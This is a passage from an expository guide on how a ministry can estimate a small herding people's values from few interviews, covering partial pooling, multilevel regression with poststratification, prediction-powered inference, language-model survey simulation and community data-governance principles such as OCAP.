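| 35% | 5 points | 0.21 | 42% | 4% |

The same 36 interviews can give a 95% or a 4% chance of a majority, depending only on what the ministry assumes about other peoples. The ministry should doubt the assumptions behind the bottom row, because the observed 69% is more than three standard deviations from what they predict. The most likely explanation is that the herders differ from these neighbours more than the ministry assumed, so it should give up that assumption before it discards the herders' answers.

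Even the 82% is slightly too high, because the formula treats the neighbours' average as exact. If that average is uncertain by 4 points, the probability falls to about 77%.

Pooling reduces error on average over many groups. In *Stein's Paradox in Statistics* (1977), Bradley Efron and Carl Morris used the first 45 batting attempts of each of 18 baseball players to predict how each would do for the rest of the season. Pulling every player's record towards the average of all 18 cut the total squared error to less than a third. But the prediction for Roberto Clemente was about as far off as before. He had succeeded in 40% of his first attempts, pooling predicted about 29%, and he finished the season at 35%. Pooling can likewise do little for a people with unusual values, and smaller errors for other groups don't help someone who studies only that people.

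More interviews reduce the problem. With 400 herders and an effective sample size of 235, the two assumptions about how much peoples differ give 64% and 69%, both clear majorities.

### Choosing the neighbours

The ministry can use the neighbours' own surveys to estimate how much peoples differ. Suppose the results for eight peoples have a standard deviation of 14 points, and sampling error alone would produce 10. Subtracting the variances leaves 0.0196 − 0.0100, or 0.0096, so the estimated standard deviation of the peoples' true values is about 10 points. With only eight peoples, the 95% interval for that standard deviation runs from 0 to about 27 points, which includes both values in the table. Publishing results under several assumptions about the standard deviation would be more honest than picking one.

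The ministry also has to decide which countries count as neighbours. Geographic distance is a weak criterion. *The Culture Within* (2026), a study of how language models represent countries, compared average answers to the World Values Survey for 903 pairs of countries. The correlation between the distance separating two countries and the difference in their answers was only 0.25. Being in different regions of the world had a similar correlation with the difference in answers, at 0.28.

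Adding a fact about how people live seems to improve the predictions. When Wang predicted European countries' answers from region and income per head, instead of from neighbours alone, the median correlation with the real country averages rose from 0.55 to 0.62, and the typical error fell slightly.

Neither study compares peoples within a country, or tests language, livelihood or religion. For a question about grazing land, livelihood is probably the best place to start, since farmers with fenced fields rarely quarrel over pasture. Peoples with related languages often share ancestors, and may share institutions such as councils of elders. Religion may matter more for a widow's inheritance than for who settles a dispute over pasture, so the best neighbours may change with the question.

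The ministry can test these hunches on the peoples it has data for. It hides one people's result and predicts it from the two or three peoples closest by distance, then from those closest by livelihood, and so on for each criterion. It repeats this for every people. The criterion with the smallest average error is the best candidate, although with eight peoples a small advantage could be luck. The ministry should choose the criterion before it sees the herders' answers, because an official who chooses afterwards can move the estimate from 54% to 42% by picking a criterion that selects peoples who dislike their elders.

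### Multilevel regression with poststratification

The 36 herders may also be unrepresentative. If interviewers found mostly men on the pastures, the 69% partly reflects who was available to interview. *Multilevel regression with poststratification* addresses both small and skewed samples. Andrew Gelman and Thomas Little proposed it in 1997, and political scientists use it to estimate opinion in American states from national polls.

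The analyst first divides the population into cells, such as women on the pastures. The regression then describes how answers vary with people's traits:

log-odds of choosing elders = overall level + effect of sex + effect of town or pasture + effect of people

The log-odds are the logarithm of the share who choose elders divided by the share who don't. Predicting the log-odds keeps every estimated share between 0 and 100%. The analyst fits the regression to everyone in the survey, including non-herders. The regression is "multilevel" because it partially pools the effects. The estimated effect for a people with thousands of respondents depends almost entirely on their own answers, while the effect for a people with 36 shrinks towards the average of the others. The fitted regression gives an estimate for every cell, even one with only two respondents.

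Poststratification is the last step. The analyst multiplies each cell's estimate by that cell's share of the population, according to a census, and adds up the results. For the herders, it might look like this:

| Cell | Share of herders in the census | Interviewed | Chose elders | Estimate from the regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men in town | 10% | 4 | 2 | 42% |
| Women in town | 10% | 2 | 1 | 38% |
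| Men on the pastures | 40% | 22 | 17 | 70% |
| Women on the pastures | 40% | 8 | 5 | 58% |

The total is 0.1 × 42 + 0.1 × 38 + 0.4 × 70 + 0.4 × 58, or about 59%. It is ten points below the raw 69%, partly because men on the pastures made up 61% of the sample but only 40% of herders, and partly because the regression moved the cell estimates towards those for the rest of the country.

The method can correct for a badly skewed sample. For *Forecasting elections with non-representative polls* (2015), Gelman and three colleagues surveyed Xbox users before the 2012 American presidential election. Men made up 93% of the respondents, but the adjusted estimates were in line with those of leading poll analysts. However, the survey had hundreds of thousands of respondents, including many from the rarer groups, and the researchers had good data on the make-up of the electorate.

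The herders' ministry may have no such figures. Many censuses don't ask about ethnic group, and census takers miss people who move. If officials counted most of the herders in town but few on the pastures, the census might show that half of all herders live in town. The same four estimates would then give 52% instead of 59%, and the calculation would not reveal the mistake.

An analyst can also leave out the trait that matters. If the survey didn't record which people each respondent belongs to, the regression can't distinguish herders from other rural residents of the same age and sex. In the running example, only 20% of the country's other inhabitants want elders to settle disputes, so the estimate for herders would be close to 20%. Recording who is a herder fixes this only if the sample contains herders, because without them the estimated effect of being a herder is the average effect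 for all peoples. The method also assumes that the people interviewed in each cell resemble the others in that cell. If interviewers reached only camps near the road, and elders have lost their authority there, census counts can't correct the result.

### Correcting a model's predictions with real answers

A language model can produce a prediction for any number of herders at almost no cost. *Prediction-powered inference* uses a small number of real answers to correct a large number of predictions. For an average, the estimate is

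average prediction for everyone on a large list + average of (real answer − prediction) among those interviewed

Suppose the ministry has a list of 20,000 herders with their age, sex and home, and a model predicts that 40% of them favour the elders. For the 400 herders whom interviewers reached, the model predicts 42%, but 70% actually choose the elders. The model's prediction for these 400 is 28 points too low, so the ministry adds 28 points to the 40% and estimates 68% for the whole list.

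The interviews corrected the model's error of nearly 30 points, but they would have given 70% without the model. The predictions added only a 2-point adjustment, because the interviewed herders seemed slightly more favourable to elders than the herders on the list. This adjustment removes some of the error due to who happened to be interviewed if the model can tell which herders are more favourable, but otherwise it only adds noise.

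The idea is older than language models. Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, shows that the PPI formula for estimating an average is algebraically the same as one survey statisticians published in 1976. Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025), in *The Mixed Subjects Design*, brought the idea to sociology, treating human answers as the gold standard and language-model predictions as extra information.

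### What the predictions are worth

The best possible gain follows from how closely predictions track individual answers. Let Y be a herder's real answer and f the prediction. With n interviews, the variance of the plain survey average is Var(Y)/n. If the list is very long, the corrected estimate has a variance of about Var(Y − λf)/n, where λ is a number by which the analyst scales the predictions up or down. Expanding the numerator gives

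Var(Y − λf) = Var(Y) − 2λ Cov(Y, f) + λ² Var(f)

This is smallest when λ = Cov(Y, f)/Var(f), and it then equals Var(Y) × (1 − r²), where r is the correlation between predictions and answers. The corrected estimate is therefore as precise as a plain survey with

effective sample size = n / (1 − r²)

The table applies this to some measured correlations. The last column shows what each would add to 400 clustered interviews, which are equivalent to 235 independent ones.

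| Predictions | r | Best-case gain | Added to 235 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small language models in Wang's main tests, highest median | 0.028 | 0.08% | less than 1 |
| The better of those models, with the ends of the answer scale labelled | 0.079 | 0.6% | 1 or 2 |
| Wang's regression on five facts about each person | 0.21 | 4.6% | 11 |
| GPT-5-mini on how Americans rate their own health | 0.44 | 24% | 57 |

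Doubling the effective sample size would require a correlation of 0.71, far higher than anyone should expect for a question about values.

The GPT-5-mini figure comes from *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (Wei and Zhu, 2026), which tested the method on 83 questions from two large American surveys, with census-style records of over three million people as the list. Ordinary statistical models trained on earlier rounds of the same surveys increased the effective sample size by an average of 12% for health questions and 7.5% for opinion questions. The best language models increased it by less than 3% for either type. Some questions had much larger gains, such as about 35% for self-rated health, but many political and social attitudes were hard to predict from age, income and similar facts.

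Wei and Zhu do see a use for language models where nobody has earlier answers to train on. On self-rated health, the statistical model's predictions had a correlation of 0.33 with the real answers after training on 100 people and 0.46 after 1,000, so GPT-5-mini did nearly as well as a model trained on 1,000. *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (2026) turns this kind of comparison into a measure called *equivalent sample size*, the smallest number of real cases a chosen standard method needs to predict as well as the language model. A figure near 1,000 for Americans' health is respectable. Nobody can calculate the figure for herders and elders without interviewing herders, but it is probably no more than a handful.

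Careless use of the model can make the estimate worse than using the survey alone. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) points out that with a long list, the original version, which leaves the predictions unscaled (λ = 1), improves precision only if Var(f) is less than twice Cov(Y, f). In Wang's main test, the simulated answers varied about 60% as much as real ones and had a correlation of 0.028 with them. Those figures imply a variance about 1.33 times that of the plain survey, so the ministry would lose a quarter of its effective sample. Choosing λ from the data prevents most of this loss, but a λ estimated from 36 herders would be little better than a guess.

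The method also needs a list that covers the same population as the interviews. If the ministry's list holds mainly herders in town, the average prediction reflects the town, and the correction from the interviews no longer cancels the model's error. The method also does not correct for parts of the population that the survey missed. Song and colleagues warn against training the predictor on the same answers that are later used to correct it, because this makes the predictor look more accurate than it is and the margins of error too narrow.

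For the herders, then, a language model's guesses about individuals add almost nothing to real interviews. A guess about the whole people could still replace the neighbours' average in partial pooling, and its weight would depend on how wrong such guesses usually are. In Wang's European data, the neighbour average was typically off by 0.056 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the language model by 0.18. If the errors were the same size for the herders, which is optimistic, the neighbour average would get about two thirds of the weight and the 36 answers the rest. The model's guess, used instead of the neighbour average, would get about a sixth.

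### Training a model on surveys of other countries

These weights could change if someone built a better predictor. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, trained seven models on World Values Survey results from 46 countries. Each training example named a country and a question, and training moved the model's probabilities for the answer letters closer to the real shares of respondents who chose each answer. The researchers then tested the models on countries they had left out of this training, including eight in Africa.

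Each prediction's score is 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence, so a perfect prediction scores 1. On the African countries, training raised the score of one small model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, from 0.650 to 0.881 for questions it had trained on with other countries. On new questions about politics, it reached only 0.783.

As a control, Cao and colleagues replaced the country's name in the prompt with a random one. The trained model still scored 0.826 on the practised questions, so about three quarters of the gain did not depend on knowing which country it was describing. The model had mostly learned how people anywhere tend to answer these questions, which is useful but is also reflected in the neighbours' average.

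Cao and colleagues compared the trained models with an average of the training countries, which scored only 0.509 on the African countries. That score is hard to believe, because a model given the wrong country's name scored 0.826, and a real average of 46 countries' answers should not do so much worse. Until someone explains the gap, we can't conclude from the study that a trained model beats a simple average. The eight countries were also left out of only the extra training, and Llama 3's original training data may have included information about their survey results. The trained models' predictions still varied less between countries than real answers do.

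### Personas built from measured values

*Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues, 2026) simulates survey respondents using real people's values instead of their age or income. The researchers turned individual World Values Survey respondents' answers on subjects such as religion and authority into short descriptions. A language model then used these to predict how each person would answer other survey questions, and the researchers averaged its predictions for each country.

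Across ten countries and twelve models, these value personas usually predicted a country's average answers better than prompts that gave only the country's name or people's demographic traits. The improvement was largest for countries that tend to be underrepresented in training data, such as Ghana, and relatively few personas were enough to produce most of it. The simulated answers still varied too little, so the researchers added a correction that spreads a prediction over more of the scale without changing its average.

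The method can't describe a society that nobody has surveyed, because the personas for Ghana come from Ghanaians' own answers. But it might help the ministry learn more from a short interview. If 36 herders answered ten general questions about religion, family and authority, a model could use their answers to predict how they would answer questions that interviewers had no time to ask. Abels and colleagues don't report whether an ordinary regression on the same answers, or an average of neighbouring countries, would have predicted the answers as well. They also warn that the values they used have been studied a lot, so models may handle them better than less documented ones.

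### Comparing simulated people with a lookup table

*When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) tested four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 16 values questions from 63 countries. The baseline to beat was a table listing the most common answer among real people with the same country, age group, sex, education and type of settlement (urban or rural).

The table predicted about 39% of individual answers exactly. The models did 11 to 22 points worse, and giving partial credit for near misses didn't change the result. On American social attitudes, the best models only tied with a similar table. When they could state percentages, all the models except the smallest described the overall spread of answers fairly well, so getting the overall spread right is no evidence that the details are right.

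The models also exaggerated the differences between groups. On whether the government or individuals should be responsible for providing for people, real respondents with different levels of education differed by less than 5 points, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 put the difference at 74 points. The small models in Wang's study had made almost no use of such facts about a person, so a newer model may go from underusing them to overusing them. The ministry could get a table in which nearly all old herders back the elders and nearly all young ones want a court, when the generations hardly disagree.

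The comparison is unfair to the models in one respect, because Chen and colleagues built the lookup table from other respondents in the same countries, and nobody could build such a table for a people without a survey. The benchmark shows that a model is a poor substitute for existing data, but it doesn't show whether a model is better than the neighbours when there are no data.

### Hiding a society to test the method

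Researchers can test that question directly by choosing a well-surveyed society with little text online, hiding its answers, predicting them, and checking whether the prediction is closer to the real answers than the average of its neighbours is. If an estimator fails this test, there is no good reason to use it on the herders. None of the studies above ran the test. Wang's comes closest because it uses neighbours as the standard, but it covers Europe, where every country has plenty of text.

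The result is meaningful only if the hidden answers stay out of the estimator's training, its settings and the choice of neighbours. Researchers can't remove published survey reports from the data a language model has already been trained on, so the best material is a survey whose results come out after the model's training ends. They should register their predictions before they see the results. They should also run the model with the name of another people in the prompt, as Cao and colleagues did, to check whether it uses anything specific to the hidden society.

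Testing an estimator on one society is not enough, even with forty questions, because an estimator that misjudges a society will often do so on many questions at once. If it beats predictions based on neighbouring societies in seven cases out of ten, that could easily be chance, since a fair coin has a 17% probability of landing heads at least seven times in ten tosses. Nine out of ten would be convincing, since the probability of at least nine heads is about 1%, provided the ten societies are not all closely related.

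The estimator should also report the uncertainty of each prediction. If it gives 95% intervals for a hundred predictions, about 95 of those intervals should contain the true figure. An estimator with slightly larger errors and reliable intervals would be more useful to the ministry than one that is usually close but sometimes wrong by 40 points without warning.

In the version of the test that best matches the herders' case, the researchers draw 36 respondents at random from the hidden society, give their answers to each method, and score its predictions against everyone else's answers. The estimator has to be more accurate than simply pooling the 36 answers with the neighbours' average, which anyone can do on paper.

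## Giving the measured values to a model and testing the result

Suppose the ministry completes its 400 interviews. It finds that 70% of herders want elders to settle land disputes in general, but only 40% want elders to decide when a widow and her husband's brothers both claim his well. The ministry wants the language model behind its advice service to use these results. Developers have six main ways to bring a society's values into a model, and each needs something different from the society.

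| Method | What it requires | Could the ministry use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name the society in the prompt | Nothing new | Yes |
| Write the prompt in the society's language | A written language that the model has learned | No |
| Put survey answers in the prompt | Answers from members of the society | Yes, after the interviews |
| Train the model further on the society's text | A large body of text | No |
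| Fine-tune the model on survey answers | Answers to many questions | Perhaps, with a longer questionnaire |
| Preference training | Members' choices between possible replies | Only with interpreters and recordings |

*Fine-tuning* means training a finished model a little more, on a small set of examples chosen for one purpose.

### Naming the society and using its language

In Wang's European test, nearly all of the model's accuracy came from the country's name. How the prompt uses the name also matters. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, asked four models 101 questions from the World Values Survey, for 13 combinations of country and language. One prompt gave only the question, in the local language. For Jordan, for example, the others had the user mention being from Jordan, told the model to answer as if it were from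 Jordan, or asked it how someone from Jordan would answer.

The researchers measured the gap between the model's answer and real people's answers on a scale from 0 to 1. When they asked GPT-5.4 to predict someone else's answer, the gap fell from 0.343 to 0.270. When they had it play a person from the country, the gap fell only to 0.313, and mentioning the user's country hardly reduced it. Prediction also worked best for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 did equally well with either method. Each model gave a single answer, so the gap could not reach zero on questions on which people disagree.

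The improvements were largest on religion and smaller on trust in institutions and democracy, where some models got worse. The ministry wants to know which institution herders trust to settle a quarrel, so naming the herders will probably help less than it did on average.

Translating the prompt can greatly change a model's answers. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* gives an example from Jordan, where 90% of people choose security over freedom when forced to pick one. In the United States, 70% choose freedom. When Jian and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-72B in English to answer as Jordanians, it put all its probability on freedom, but when they asked in Arabic, it put 79% on security.

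Most results were less striking. Across 27 countries, prompts in Chinese, Arabic or Spanish usually improved accuracy, but the Llama 3 models got worse in Arabic. In four of the eight models, the gains went mostly to particular language groups, which changed which countries were at a disadvantage without reducing the inequality between them. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) reports similarly varied results for newer models, which understate how much societies differ. In 16 societies with translated questionnaires, local-language prompts removed 69% of that shortfall for Claude Opus 4.6 but only 22% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

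Translating a prompt into the local language does little to bring a model's answers closer to local ones if the prompt doesn't name the country. In the test by Wedgwood and colleagues, translation alone moved three of the four models slightly further from local answers. They also asked Jais, a small model built for Arabic, to predict answers in Egypt, Jordan and Morocco. It moved away from people's real answers on average, while all four general-purpose models moved towards them. Nobody can even write a prompt in the herders' language.

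### Putting survey answers in the prompt

The most effective change Jian and colleagues tested was to show the model some of the group's own answers. To predict how low-income women in a country would answer one question, for example, they picked three related questions from the same survey. They told the model what share of those women had given each answer to the three questions, then asked it the target question.

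This raised accuracy for most of the nine models and usually made it more even across countries. The researchers measured unevenness by the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the 59 countries' accuracy scores divided by their average. For GLM-4-9B, this coefficient fell from 0.0486 to 0.0255. The model's average accuracy was initially 0.74, so the standard deviation across countries was about 0.036, and the extra answers roughly halved that deviation.

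GLM-4-9B's improvement came from choosing related questions by the words they shared with the target question. In another version, the model expanded the target question in its own words before the search, and the gains were less reliable. When the question was how far Mexicans trust people of another nationality, this version moved Qwen2.5-7B back towards its original wrong answer. The researchers suspect that the model's wording led the search to evidence that fitted the model's assumptions.

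The method needs survey answers from the same subgroup of the society being studied, so it can extend an existing survey to new questions but cannot be used for a society nobody has surveyed. Questions that share words often belong to one series, such as questions about trusting neighbours, strangers and foreigners, so copying the answers to the closest question might have worked as well. The researchers did not test this, because they compared the method with unaided models.

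After its interviews, the ministry can do something simpler and give the model the results themselves. A note in the prompt might read:

"In a 2026 survey of 400 herders, 70% said elders should settle land disputes, with a margin of error of about 6 points. Only 40% said so when a widow claimed her husband's well against his brothers. The survey did not ask about marriage or the inheritance of animals."

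The last sentence is there because a model will otherwise tend to stretch a finding about land to cover marriage.

Models readily follow such notes, whether or not they are true. *The Culture Within* tested three models on 9,261 everyday situations, based on an online guide to customs in 75 countries. When the prompt named only the country, 58% to 75% of the models' free answers fitted the documented norm. Stating the norm as well raised this to between 93% and 96%. When the prompt stated the opposite of the norm, only 16% to 43% of answers fitted the documented one. In a smaller sample, attributing the false norm to a guide to local customs cut the figure to 8% or less for all three models. If the user expressed doubt about the false norm, the figure rose to between 43% and 91%.

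The models often had the right answer available. In one experiment, the researchers stopped Llama-3.1-8B from using the false statement while it wrote its reply. This raised the share of fitting answers from 26% to 89% on questions the model had answered correctly from the country's name alone, but helped very little on questions it had got wrong.

A model has almost no other information about the herders against which to check a false claim. If the advice service finds a district officer's report from 1931 in its document collection, the model will probably present the customs it describes as current. The ministry should therefore decide which documents the service can search and label each with its date and source.

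### Changing the model itself

One possible remedy for missing text is to train a model further on text in the society's language. Jian and colleagues compared Llama-2-7B with six versions that another team had trained further on Arabic, Japanese, Russian, Serbian, Thai or Turkish. Average accuracy rose for all six language groups. For Arabic the average rise was only about 1.6%, and results ranged from a gain of 3.4% in Morocco to a loss of 1.2% in Jordan. Arabic text comes from many societies, so more of it need not help with each one. Similarly, more text in the national language of the herders' country would mostly reflect the majority.

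Fine-tuning on survey answers aims at values more directly, but it can understate how much people disagree. In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Ziaei (2026) fine-tuned models on World Values Survey answers from 12 countries and tested them on six questions left out of the training. Each prompt described a real respondent's age, sex, country and general outlook, and the model predicted that person's answer. Fine-tuning raised the share of answers the best model predicted exactly from 49.7% to 57.9%. But the standard deviation of its predictions was only half that of people's real answers, down from 64%. For Nigeria it was 11%, compared with 70% to 87% for the rich Western countries.

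Rewarding a model for correct guesses about individuals encourages it to give the majority answer for everyone. Suppose 70% of herders favour the elders and a model can't predict which ones. If it answers "elders" for everyone, it is right 70% of the time. If it answers "elders" for a random 70% of people, to match the group's actual split, it is right only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). A developer who looks only at accuracy will choose the model that answers "elders" for everyone and leaves out the other 30%.

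In Ziaei's test, always giving each country's most common answer would have scored 63.2%, more than any model, while showing no disagreement within a country. However, that baseline was computed from the test answers themselves. Making the best model's output more random did not restore the spread of answers, because the model still put nearly all its probability on one answer. Mixing in predictions from a less heavily trained source raised the share of the spread it kept from 51% to 62%, but only to 36% for Nigeria. Training on the shares of people giving each answer, as Cao and colleagues did, removes the reward for guessing the majority answer.

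Fine-tuning for one group can also harm another. In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026) had three models estimate how important God is to 63 groups of Chinese, Slovak and American people. They then took two models and fine-tuned each on the five groups it had described worst, using those groups' answers to questions about other subjects. For Bielik-11B, a Polish model, all five groups were American, and its error for them fell by 17% on average. Training took less than 15 minutes on one processor.

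Bielik's average error for the Chinese groups rose by 50%, and the five groups with the highest error were now all Chinese and mostly over 65. Across all the groups left out of the training, the average change was too small to be statistically significant, because improvements for Slovaks offset much of the increase in error. The researchers explain that training pushed the model's answers upwards for everyone, which made them more accurate for religious Americans and Slovaks but less accurate for secular Chinese people. That explanation also weakens their claim that the model had learned something about American culture from the other questions. Fine-tuning Qwen3-4B, a smaller Chinese model, made its answers worse for four of the five target groups. These results come from a single test question, but they are reason enough for the ministry to check whether training makes the model less accurate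 for neighbouring farmers.

Preference training did not consistently help either. Jian and colleagues tried two training methods on five models, using human and AI judgements of which reply was better. Most of the resulting models were no more accurate than before, and most performed no more evenly across countries. Training on human judgements reduced accuracy less than training on AI judgements. The judgements came from a general collection about helpful and harmless replies, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if herders compared replies about herders' quarrels. Herders could compare recorded replies, but Re3Culture found that users mostly judge replies by helpfulness, so interviewers would probably have to ask about values directly.

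### Recognising a norm and following it

Much of the evidence so far comes from multiple-choice questions, where a model only has to recognise the right option, whereas the herders' advice service will have to write its own answers. In *The Culture Within*, the models picked the documented behaviour from two options 76% to 87% of the time when the prompt named the country, while 58% to 75% of their free answers matched it. Guessing explains part of the difference, since a random choice between two options is right half the time.

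The gap can be far wider. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) tested models on the culture of the Igbo, a people of southeastern Nigeria, and had human judges score 1,415 free answers. GPT-4o mini chose the right option 87.0% of the time, but only 2.3% of its free answers gave a fully correct explanation. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the strongest model tested, scored 97.2% and 26.0% on the same measures. A fully correct explanation is a demanding standard, and both models are old. Still, most of the models did no better in English than in Igbo, so poor command of Igbo can't be the main reason.

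*The "Knowledge-Behavior Gap" in Cultural Taboo Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that two other models, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-8B, often identified a cultural taboo correctly and then failed to respect it in their replies. In the herders' case, a model might correctly say that guests never water their animals before the host's, then plan a visitor's day so that he waters his first. Testers who only asked the model about the rule would miss this mistake.

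### An acceptance test

*Towards A Cultural Intelligence and Values Inference Quality Benchmark for Community Values* (Johnson, Reddick and Smith, 2025) proposes CIVIQ, the most ambitious plan for testing a model against one community's values, in this case those of Black Americans. The researchers have published the design but no results. CIVIQ adapts KorNAT, which tests how well models match South Korean values and knowledge. The researchers would collect topics from Black media and from long-standing disputes such as reparations and school funding. A language model would then draft questions, and trained Black survey editors would revise them twice. The researchers aim for 4,000 questions about values and 6,000 about common knowledge, with more than 6,000 respondents recruited mainly at local events.

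The ministry should copy the use of community editors and in-person recruitment. It can't copy the drafting, because the language model would work from articles and the herders have none. Ten thousand questions would also be far too many for a people of 300,000. A few dozen that herders helped to write would be more useful.

CIVIQ's scoring is also flawed because it rewards the loss of disagreement that Ziaei found. A model's score is the share of respondents who chose the same answer as it did, averaged over all questions. If 70% of herders favour the elders, a model that always says "elders" scores 0.70, the highest possible, while one that reproduces the 70–30 split scores 0.58. The plan treats a score above 0.5 as agreement with the majority, but on KorNAT's five-point questions even a perfect model could reach only 0.450. Merging the answers into agree, neutral and disagree raised that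 maximum to 0.626. Johnson and colleagues intend to calculate the maximum for their own questions before deciding whether to merge answers.

The ministry should design its test before anyone changes the model, and withhold some answers from the developer. It could hand over the interviews from 25 of its 50 clusters and keep the other 25 for testing. Splitting by cluster means the developer never sees answers from the neighbours of people in the test. The 200 test interviews have a margin of error of 9 points, so they can reveal large errors but not small ones.

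Withholding some people's answers is not enough to test the model if the service will also face questions the survey never asked. *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions* (2025) separates two tasks. In one, a model learns from a few answers to a question and estimates the rest. In the other, it predicts answers to a question, or from a group, that it has never seen. To test the second, the ministry should withhold all the questions on one subject, such as marriage, because the model could infer too much about a withheld question on pasture from answers to a related one about wells.

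The developer then puts the same questions to the unmodified model, the unmodified model with the ministry's note in its prompt, and the fine-tuned model, if there is one. If the fine-tuned model does no better than the unmodified model with the note, the ministry should use the note, which it can correct in an afternoon.

To check whether the model understates disagreement, the ministry can compare the standard deviations of the real and simulated answers. When 70% of people choose one of two answers, the standard deviation is √(0.7 × 0.3), or 0.46. If the model's simulated herders choose elders 95% of the time, the standard deviation is only 0.22, less than half as large. The ministry also needs to compare the shares, because a model that reversed the majority and predicted 30% would have the right standard deviation. It should make both comparisons separately for women and men, and for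 town and pasture, because a stereotype often shows up as an exaggerated difference between groups. It should also ask the model the same questions about the neighbouring farmers and the national majority, to see whether the change has made those answers worse.

For open-ended situations, the model should write its reply without seeing any options. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) takes this approach to predicting opinions, partly because the order of options can influence a model's choice. A second model then sorts the replies into answer categories. Its sorting agreed moderately well with an expert's (0.66, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The ministry could use a sorting model to check whether replies match its survey, but only herders can judge whether a reply makes sense in their lives.

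Herders could help write 30 situations, such as a brother who sells a shared bull or a widow who finds her well locked. An interpreter would record the unmodified and modified models' replies to each situation, in random order. Five herders would then listen separately, without knowing which model produced which reply. They would say which reply better describes what people there expect, whether anyone could follow the advice in each, and whether either misrepresents herders. The five should include a widow, a young man from town and someone from a valley where the elders are unpopular.

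If most raters prefer the modified model in 21 of the 30 situations, the result is unlikely to be luck, because a fair coin lands heads at least 21 times in 30 only about 2% of the time. But the majority can hide a serious failure. If the widow finds the advice useless in every inheritance case, the ministry should fix those replies even if the other four raters like them. The ministry should also play the same replies to several more widows, because she can't speak for all of them.

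### Users who don't share the values

An accurate description of herders as a group may not fit the herder who is asking. In the earlier example, only 30% of herders in town favoured the elders, and people in town are the most likely to have a phone and use the service. If the model treats every herder who writes to it as favouring the elders, it will be wrong about seven in ten of the users in town.

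Models can make this kind of assumption without being told to. In the test by Wedgwood and colleagues, mentioning the user's country moved all four models' answers further from their English defaults than translation alone did, even though the prompt never asked for an answer typical of that country. The researchers take no position on whether this shift is desirable. It seems reasonable for a model to mention local expectations that could affect the user, but it should not assume the user shares them.

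Developers also need to test separately how a model describes a norm and how it chooses when one applies. *Whose Norms?* (2026) compares models' answers about what they would do with their answers about what is socially appropriate. Personal preference prevailed in 32.5% of the models' answers about what they would do and 15.3% of their answers about what is appropriate, a much wider gap than among the human participants. A good score on describing what herders expect is therefore weak evidence of what advice the same model will give.

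The ministry can test for this by submitting the same dispute as three invented users. A man says only that his neighbour has taken over his grazing land, a second man adds that he trusts the elders, and a widow with the same complaint adds that the elders are her late husband's cousins. The model should tell all three that most herders take such cases to the elders, that they can also go to court, and what the neighbours may think if they do. It can then advise them differently, for example by asking the first man what he wants, helping the second prepare for a hearing, and helping the widow find a court officer who speaks her language.

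Users will sometimes contradict the survey. Training a model on false claims can make it better at rejecting them. In *The Culture Within*, such training raised the share of answers that kept to the documented norm to between 85% and 93%, even for countries left out of the training. But it also made the models 5 to 7 points less likely to follow a norm that was true. *The Culture Within* warns that a model trained this way may dismiss someone who describes a real custom of their own community. A herder who says his valley sends land quarrels to a council of women may be right, because the survey averaged over many valleys. The model should give him the survey's figure, say that his valley may differ, and base its advice on his account.

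## Who may collect and correct the findings, and what to do when doubt remains

Each of the 400 herders in the ministry's survey can agree to an interview or refuse one. But the published result, that 70% of herders want elders to settle land disputes, describes 300,000 people. The ministry asked very few of them, and the result also covers any who refused.

### When individual consent falls short

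Research ethics mostly protects individual participants. An interviewer explains the study, the person agrees, and the researchers leave out names. This can keep neighbours from learning what a herder said, but it doesn't protect the herders as a people if a newspaper or a language model repeats an unflattering result about them.

In 2010, geneticists published a study of the DNA of four San, members of the hunting and gathering peoples of southern Africa. San leaders found some of the conclusions private and pejorative. When they asked how the researchers had obtained consent, the researchers replied that ethics committees had approved the project. Roger Chennells, a lawyer who has long worked with the San, described what seems to be the same case to the Mail & Guardian. He said that four old people had agreed through a translator, but that their consent did not cover what the researchers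 did.

A survey can cause the same trouble. *The First Nations Principles of OCAP®*, by the First Nations Information Governance Centre, lists several studies that damaged trust, including a 1970s study of alcoholism in Barrow, Alaska. Researchers had interviewed a sample of residents, but newspapers treated the results as a judgment on the whole town.

The case for asking a group's permission before publishing a study of it is strongest when few other studies of it exist. Nobody asks the Finns before publishing a survey of Finns, but Finland has statisticians, newspapers and ministers who can answer a bad study, and thousands of other studies to compare it with. The ministry's figure may be the only one about the herders for twenty years.

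Asking for the group's agreement also carries a risk, because someone has to answer on its behalf. If the elders answer, they can block a survey about whether elders judge fairly. The group's agreement should add to each person's consent and never replace it. The ministry also has to decide what the group's representatives may refuse.

### Rules that communities have written

In 1998, a committee for a health survey of First Nations, who are Indigenous peoples in Canada, drew up the principles now known as OCAP: ownership, control, access and possession. Ownership means that a community collectively owns information about itself, as a person owns personal information. Control covers every stage of research, from planning to managing the results. Access is the community's right to see data about itself, whoever holds them. Possession means physical control of the data, which makes ownership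 enforceable.

The First Nations Information Governance Centre explains that OCAP exists largely because Western law recognises no community rights in information. Each First Nation interprets the principles for itself. OCAP is a registered trademark and specific to First Nations, so the ministry could borrow its ideas but shouldn't claim to comply with it.

RNZ's *Māori-owned data storage network hailed as a significant step towards data sovereignty* (2026) describes one form of possession. Māori, the Indigenous people of New Zealand, run a storage network that encrypts what each group deposits, and only that group holds the keys. The herders have no such network, but the ministry could let them choose who keeps their interview recordings.

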